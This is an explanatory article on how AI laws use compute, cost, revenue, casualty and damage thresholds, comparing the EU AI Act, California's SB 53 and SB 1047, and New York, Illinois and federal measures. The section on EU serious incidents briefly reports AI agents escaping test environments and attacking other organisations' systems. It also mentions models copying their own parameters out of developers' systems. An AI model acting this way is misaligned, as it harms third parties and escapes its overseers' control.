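# Thresholds for catastrophic AI harm in law: compute, spending, revenue, casualty and damage figures

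## How a law decides which AI developers and which harms it covers

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous software agents. They mainly address rare and very large harms, such as a group building a biological weapon with a model's help or a model carrying out a cyberattack without supervision. Such a law has to define which developers it covers, because many firms and universities train AI models but few could plausibly cause harm on that scale. It also has to define how large a harm must be for the law to cover it, because other laws already deal with ordinary accidents and crimes.

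Legislatures have mostly used numerical thresholds to decide which AI developers and harms a law covers. The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer chip, also called FLOPs). An executive order by President Biden, which President Trump later rescinded, used 10^26. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that added a minimum training cost in dollars. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of academics to advise on what to do next. The resulting law, SB 53, is much narrower than the vetoed bill, and the California State Assembly's analysis describes it as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. New York and Illinois then passed laws that follow the same pattern, and members of Congress have proposed federal ones.

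### Coverage thresholds and harm thresholds

A coverage threshold determines, before anything has gone wrong, which developers the law applies to, while a harm threshold determines which outcomes its duties, reports or penalties concern.

*California SB 53* (2025) sets coverage thresholds for developers and a separate threshold for harm. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, chiefly to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The harm threshold is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain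 kinds.

Under SB 53, a company past the coverage threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model, even if the model never hurts anybody. If a developer is below the threshold, its model could contribute to a thousand deaths without any breach of SB 53, although negligence and criminal law would still apply. The figure of 50 people mainly determines which scenarios a large developer must plan for. It also partly determines which events a developer must report to the state, but loss of control over a frontier model is reportable even if it causes only one injury.

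The same harm threshold can have very different effects in two laws, depending on the duty attached to it. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a term with its own casualty and damage figures. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further in one respect. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on finding an imminent risk of harm above the threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

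The EU sets no casualty or damage figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes "systemic risk" under the AI Act in terms of a model's reach and its possible effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

### How to count training compute

Most coverage thresholds start from training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model. A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. In training, the model receives text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one) and predicts what comes next, and a program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The prediction step, or forward pass, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about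 twice as much. Two operations plus four makes six, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one. A model trained on the same text would reach the American threshold of 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion parameters.

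The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, accepts this formula for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter works on every token. In sparse models only some parameters work on each token, and the estimate should count only those. The factor of six is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, puts it between 5 and 8. For the model above, that range gives 3.0 to 4.8 × 10^25, still far from both thresholds.

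A developer can also count operations from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak it reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 50% of peak, this gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, 10^26 operations would take some 56 million chip-hours, or 26,000 H100s running for three months.

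The share of peak speed is the weakest part of this method. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the further training of existing models, used figures measured during training for its larger model and got about 2.2 times the compute that a flat 30% assumption would have given. The total of 4.6 × 10^23 was far below the EU threshold either way, but a difference of that size could decide whether a developer near the threshold exceeds it.

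The laws also differ on which operations count toward a model's compute total. The Commission wants developers to include the compute they use to generate private synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. In distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count either. This last exclusion is large because distillation passes on capability at low cost. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in the estimate. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or reinforcement learning, but has no rule on synthetic data, so one model may have different totals under the two laws.

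### Why lawmakers rely on proxies

Legislators worry about what a model can do. Operations, spending and revenue are proxies for that, and the case for using them is practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Newsom's advisory group, sets out three considerations for choosing a measure. These considerations explain most of the choices legislatures have made.

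One consideration in choosing a threshold is when developers can tell whether the law covers them. Developers estimate training compute before training starts, at least to budget for it. They can test for dangerous capabilities only once a model exists, and its effects on the public appear only after release. A law cannot sensibly require developers to choose training data carefully if they learn that it covers them only after the product is on sale.

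Inputs are also easier to measure than capabilities. Most engineers and accountants would agree on how to count operations and dollars, whereas experts still dispute which capability tests to trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best. But they concede that proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators use them.

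A drawback of compute thresholds is that outsiders can struggle to check them. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes repeat a risk evaluation, but may need information from inside the data centre to check a compute figure. They also cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the compute rules it examined, including the EU's, rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Revenue is easier to verify where a company publishes audited accounts, but it describes the company as a whole rather than any particular model.

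Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with a preference for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, proposed further criteria, including how hard a measure is to game. They thought compute did well on this criterion because a developer who cuts training compute to escape a law usually loses some capability too, though they were concerned that distillation was an exception.

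### Four kinds of coverage threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort coverage thresholds by what they measure, and for each kind they give a precedent from another field of law.

- Developer-level thresholds measure the company, by head count or revenue for instance. US workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs.
- Cost-level thresholds measure what went into the product. The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant.
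- Model-level thresholds measure the product itself, such as a model's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The precedent is the limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products.
- Impact-level thresholds measure use. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under this scheme, compute and compute-spending cutoffs are cost-level, and revenue cutoffs are developer-level. Capability triggers, which apply because of what a model can do, are model-level. The scheme covers only who is bound, so it doesn't include harm thresholds.

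The report generally advised matching the measure to the purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups might use head count or revenue, and one that fears misuse might use test results. The report advised against generic developer-level thresholds and said that training compute, if used at all, should be a first filter that takes little effort to apply and identifies developers for closer scrutiny. SB 53, which followed three months later, combined a compute cutoff with a revenue cutoff.

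### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Bommasani and colleagues write, "Most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries." A developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53 because of that model. With 2% more compute, it would have to publish a transparency report and notify the state of serious incidents, though nobody could tell the two models apart by their behaviour. That 2% difference is much smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission allows in an estimate of training compute.

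Arnold and Bernardo answer that every field of law has somewhat arbitrary thresholds. Governments set speed limits, for example, even though there is no clear reason to choose 65 miles per hour over 66. This is a good argument for having a threshold, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to put it. A legislature can err by setting a threshold that is over-inclusive, meaning it binds developers whom the law's purpose gives no reason to bind, or under-inclusive, meaning it misses developers whom that purpose should reach.

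A cutoff based on company size can be both too broad and too narrow. Bommasani and colleagues observe that it may cover a large, established company in another industry that is only exploring the use of AI. It may also miss a firm like DeepSeek, the Chinese developer they cite as a small entity with a hugely influential model. Changing the cutoff does not solve the problem, because a lower one covers more companies that are only exploring AI and a higher one exempts more small developers.

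Combining measures works better, at least for excluding companies the law isn't meant to cover. Because SB 53 applies its revenue cutoff only to developers that have already passed 10^26 operations, a bank with billions in revenue and no frontier model stays outside the law. A small developer with a dangerous model can still avoid the heavier duties, or all of them. California's legislators accepted this knowingly, since they included a finding in the statute that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

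Harm thresholds can fail in the same ways. SB 53 counts deaths and damage from a single incident, so a model that helped with thousands of separate thefts could cause several billion dollars of damage without any one theft reaching the law's damage threshold. However, in their chapter on incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues warn that broad criteria risk making important reports hard to find among trivial ones, and they advise starting with a narrow set of harms.

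Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated as the technology changes, so it matters a great deal who can update it. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The final SB 1047 let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, so their complaint that the bill had no updating mechanism beyond an inflation adjustment is too harsh. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the figure, but only the Legislature can make them.

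### The main laws and bills

The three state laws now in place, in California, New York and Illinois, use nearly identical definitions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out. New York's original RAISE Act based coverage on compute spending, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also had its own harm threshold, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares with California's. The New York State Legislature later replaced both with California's figures. Illinois's governor signed that state's version on 6 July 2026, Wilson Sonsini reports. In Congress, LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the systems it would prohibit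 by capability alone.

| Instrument | Status | Coverage threshold | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines for general-purpose models from August 2026 | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption the developer can contest | No figure |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
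| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Signed December 2025; replaced 2026 | More than $5 million of compute on one frontier model and $100 million in total | 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage |
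| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect in stages, 2027 and 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Virtually the same as SB 53 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | More than 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | 50 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage |
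| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced September 2026; not law | Capability: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | No figure |

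## The EU AI Act: a presumption of risk at 10^25 operations

EU negotiators were still working on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests, but it did not restrict any model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Biological models use far less compute than chatbots, so the general threshold would not have covered them. When the order was new, only one model appeared to have exceeded the biological threshold, and no publicly known model had exceeded the general one.

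According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order also required reporting of computing clusters with a speed above 10^20 operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second. That speed is the combined peak of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at half its peak, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations, enough to train a reportable model, in 23 days.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, most US state bills still use the order's main figure, 10^26 operations, as their reference point, and the EU's negotiators used it as a benchmark too. The negotiators settled on a figure ten times lower, 10^25, and went beyond reporting by requiring developers above it to test their models and reduce the risks.

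### Two tiers of duty

The AI Act binds "providers". A provider develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, and most must also keep technical documentation. A provider whose model has "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

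The lower tier has its own compute figure, which comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not the Act. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters, so the Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size. Their training had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

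The threshold of 10^23 operations is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if transcribing speech is all it does well, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be general-purpose if it has an unusually wide range of skills. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

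### How the number relates to the definition of systemic risk

The upper tier depends on two definitions, neither of which contains a number. "High-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A "systemic risk" arises from the reach or harmful effects described earlier. It must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

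Under the current text of *Article 51*, the Act's classification rule, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to a recital in the Act, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

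The definition of "high-impact" changes as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. The European Commission says that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may no longer be so in 2026, even though its training compute is still above 10^25 operations.

Lawyers can also disagree about how much the presumption proves. Article 51 reads as if high-impact capabilities were enough for classification. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must have these capabilities and also present systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. The Commission's guidelines partly agree, accepting that a highly capable model might exceptionally present no systemic risk, but they leave it to the provider to show this.

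### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider must estimate its total compute before it starts the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be months before the model exists. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because the Commission treats all further training by the same provider as work on the same model, and a model can therefore cross the threshold after release.

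It is less clear how certain a provider must be before the two weeks begin. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that the duty should arise when a developer commits resources to the main training run, and calls for more clarity on what counts as reasonable certainty. A commitment of money and chips leaves records, which makes it easier to date than a developer's expectations.

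Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can use its notification to argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The usual argument would be that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply evidence, including benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission considers these results along with how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

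Suppose a provider trains a model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations in late 2026. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 in May 2026 and three above 10^26. If the new model also scores well below the leaders on benchmarks, its provider has a plausible case for rebutting the presumption of risk. The case would be much weaker if the model scored close to the best, because the Act treats compute only as evidence of capability.

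The procedure for contesting the presumption favours the Commission. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties stop, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate the model as posing systemic risk later.

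This makes 10^25 a less rigid threshold than the 10^26 in US state laws, which give a developer no comparable way to argue that its model has only ordinary abilities. It also makes more work for the Commission, which has to examine each provider's arguments separately. That work increases as training runs grow and more models with ordinary abilities pass 10^25.

### Designating a model below the threshold

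The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes the panel as 60 independent experts.

The European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model. The criteria include the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, and its training compute, which can be estimated from cost, time or energy. They also include its inputs and outputs, benchmark performance, autonomy and access to tools. The remaining criteria concern the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business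 users in the EU have access to the model, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end users. The annex does not specify how to weigh the criteria.

A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed 10^25 operations if its provider failed to notify. The extra duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the extra duties start only when the Commission informs the provider.

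*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model of proteins, under Annex XIII, partly because of the type of data the model takes in and produces. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU threshold but ten times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order.

It is harder to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and only general-purpose models can be designated. The Commission's indicative test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and protein sequences are none of these. Its guidelines exclude specialised models of weather and physical systems on similar grounds. The Commission would have to treat ESM3 as an exception with significant generality, which is possible but not easy to defend. The American order avoided this problem by setting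 a separate threshold for biological models.

### What counts toward the total

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. Developers count only the operations that directly adjust the model's parameters toward the 10^23 figure, but they count cumulative compute toward the 10^25 figure. Cumulative compute in principle covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate the private synthetic data described earlier.

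If a developer builds a model by merging others, it must add up the compute used to train all of them. Two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations are below the threshold, but merging them produces a model that counts as 1.2 × 10^25. A developer that starts training from an existing model's parameters must likewise include the compute used to train that model. Without this rule, a developer could divide a large training run into smaller pieces and report each one separately.

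The compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data are public, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. Read literally, this rule would let a developer reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data. Reward models, which score a model's answers during later training, do not count either. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so switching to the faster low-precision arithmetic that modern chips offer does not reduce a developer's total.

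Because of the 30% margin of error, a provider can follow the guidelines and still unknowingly exceed the threshold. An estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 operations is acceptable even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, though the provider would have a duty to notify once it learned the true figure.

Operations performed after training, when people use the model, do not count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) identifies this as a gap, because a developer can get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times.

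### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies adapt models that other developers have trained. The European Commission treats such a company as a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Without this limit, a small firm that fine-tuned a leading model on its own documents would have the same duties as the company that built it.

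Take Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that anyone can download. Austria's regulator estimates its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. A third of that is 1.27 × 10^25. By the formula for training compute given earlier, a modifier would reach that figure after

(1.27 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 5.2 trillion tokens.

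A hospital group that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the limit, so it would not become the provider. A company that trained the model on six trillion more tokens would exceed the limit and become the provider. Because the original model is in the upper tier, that company would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and report serious incidents. Its documentation would need to cover only the modification.

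A modifier may not know, or be able to estimate, how much compute the original training took. In that case, if the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For Llama 3 405B that would be 1.4 trillion tokens, so a modifier without this figure faces a much stricter limit. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure, but the fallback gives the original provider no reason to share it.

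The rule can also treat identical training differently depending on who does it. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company trains it with 2 × 10^24 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the second company does not become the provider because its addition is only 22% of the original, less than a third. If the original developer had done the same extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still argue that the second company's change was significant, since the one-third figure is only an indication.

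A more serious weakness is that a modification can be dangerous even if it uses little compute. Ansari points out that fine-tuning removes safety measures built into a model, and this can take far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission holds modifiers responsible for very large changes because the original provider could not reasonably foresee them, which implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller ones in its own risk assessment. But that is difficult for a model that anyone can download and alter. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its test and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

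### Serious incidents without a casualty figure

The AI Act has no equivalent of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's SB 53. Under the European Union's text, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
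- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, also treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as reportable, even if nobody is hurt. These include cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how providers can comply, sets reporting deadlines by type of incident. CSIS lists them as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms. Infrastructure failures and security breaches probably have shorter deadlines than deaths because they can continue or spread while the authorities are unaware of them.

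A rule that required 50 casualties would not have covered two cases from July 2026, in which press accounts mention no deaths. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies informed the Commission before they went public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Commission officials called these briefings voluntary, so the cases do not settle whether the EU definition covers a model's attack on another organisation's computers.

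The drawback of the EU's approach is its vagueness. The law sets no dollar figure for "serious" harm to property, and "indirectly" could cover a great deal. For example, when a person dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, its provider may not be able to tell whether the model contributed. Broad criteria can also bury important reports among trivial ones, as the California advisory group warned. A casualty threshold is easier to apply, but regulators may miss many smaller incidents that point to the same fault before one is large enough to meet it.

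The contrast between one death in the EU's definition of a serious incident and more than 50 in SB 53 also applies only to reporting. Under the EU Act, the risks a provider must plan for depend on the broader definition of systemic risk, whereas SB 53 uses its figures to define those risks too.

### Updating the threshold, and enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU has no schedule or formula for these updates.

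Erben and colleagues address this problem in one of six external studies on general-purpose models that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published in October 2025. They propose reviewing the threshold regularly, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they also recommend raising it to 10^26. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

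By CSIS's count for May 2026, a threshold of 10^26 would have reduced the number of models under the presumption from about eighteen to three. For a model between 10^25 and 10^26, the provider must currently show that it is not among the most advanced. Under the higher threshold, the Commission would instead have to establish that the model has high-impact capabilities or designate it under Annex XIII. This would save providers work by making the AI Office responsible for finding dangerous models below the threshold, which is a good exchange only if the office has the staff and test results to do so.

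The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text of *Article 51*. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act, also left it unchanged, but postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order providers to withdraw them from the market and impose fines. News' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026) put the maximum fine at 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines give a lower maximum for model providers of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025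 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about safety, security and outside testing, and others about copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the safety requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. She put the number of recipients of the copyright requests at about 20, while Mondaq reports more than 30. In October Virkkunen was still assessing the replies.

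*Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. Without the list, outsiders cannot check which models the Commission has classified, or whether any provider has successfully contested the presumption.

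## California's SB 1047: a $100 million training cost and $500 million in damage

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature in February 2024, while the EU was completing the AI Act. He took the figure of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order but attached much heavier duties to it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill in seven months. Both houses passed the last version by the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

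### Which models the bill covered

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of a "covered model". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate that cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, even if they owned their chips or got a discount from a cloud provider.

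Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the compute cost more than $10 million.

From 2026, all the dollar amounts would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the operations figures, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed reasonably likely to cause critical harm, as well as federal thresholds and outside comments. As *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out, only the Legislature could have changed the dollar amounts beyond the inflation adjustment.

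### How the definition changed between drafts

In the early drafts, a model could be covered without reaching 10^26 operations. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, a second clause covered any model trained with enough compute that its performance on commonly used benchmarks could be expected to be similar to or better than that of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The clause was meant to account for rising algorithmic efficiency. If better methods let a developer reach that level with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2027, the bill would still have applied.

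This clause set a fixed performance level, whereas the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve. As methods improved, more developers would have reached the fixed level, including some far behind the leaders. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics feared this would happen with smaller models.

The clause was also hard to apply. The Senate committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The largest models of the time had probably used only about 10^25 operations, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that nobody had yet tested.

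The marked-up draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) from 5 June shows that amendments removed the performance test and added the $100 million test. Before the change, a model had to meet only one of two tests, one of which could cover models trained with less compute. Afterwards, it had to meet two tests of size.

A second change, later in June, removed the "limited duty exemption". Developers could previously claim it by certifying that a model would not have hazardous capabilities, for instance because it would be no more capable than a model already known to lack them. Business groups complained that developers had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this was confusing, and also thought an exemption made little sense in a bill that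 treated models above a certain size as inherently risky. Without the exemption, developers of covered models had no equivalent of the EU procedure for contesting the presumption of risk.

The rule for fine-tuned models changed three times. At first, the original developer was responsible for every modified copy, however much someone else had retrained it. The June drafts transferred responsibility once fine-tuning used 25% of the original compute, and later once it used 3 × 10^25 operations. In August, Wiener added the $10 million minimum. Writing for one of the bill's co-sponsors, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could lower this minimum, so small fine-tuning projects would never bring obligations.

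| Version | New models | Fine-tuned models | Agency power over the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Stayed with the original developer | None |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | New developer responsible above 25% of the original compute | None |
| Late June | Same | New developer responsible from 3 × 10^25 operations | Operations figures only, from 2027 |
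| Final | Same | New developer responsible from 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | Same |

A fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is a smaller share of the original compute for larger models. It is 30% for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the one-third in the European Commission's guidelines, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

The Assembly committee's more serious worry was that a developer might be unable to guarantee a model's safety against so much retraining by others. It cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples. The committee estimated that those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the original training text.

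The August amendment may have widened this gap. The final text defines a fine-tuned "derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible, as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost *above* $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, which may be enough to remove a model's safeguards. The Legislature probably didn't intend this, and a court might have read the clause differently.

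### Converting operations into dollars

The cost of 10^26 operations depends on how fast a chip works in practice and what an hour of its time costs. Take a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the H100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In an hour it performs

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations.

Dividing 10^26 by this gives about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the training run costs about $140 million and passes both of SB 1047's tests. (The estimate of 56 million chip-hours given earlier assumed 50% of peak.)

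Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed the same hourly price in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) but got half the cost, about $69 million. His estimate was lower because he assumed the H100 would use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast. For the older A100 chip, at 80 cents an hour, he got $119 million. He suggested multiplying such estimates by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which brings the H100 figure to $104 million.

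These estimates fall on both sides of $100 million, although all are for the same number of operations. A developer could have avoided coverage under SB 1047 by training in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas precision doesn't affect coverage under the EU's rules. The bill also had no rule on whether failed runs counted toward the cost. It left the calculation to the developer's reasonable assessment, and a developer just above the threshold would have had reason to choose the assumptions that gave the lowest total.

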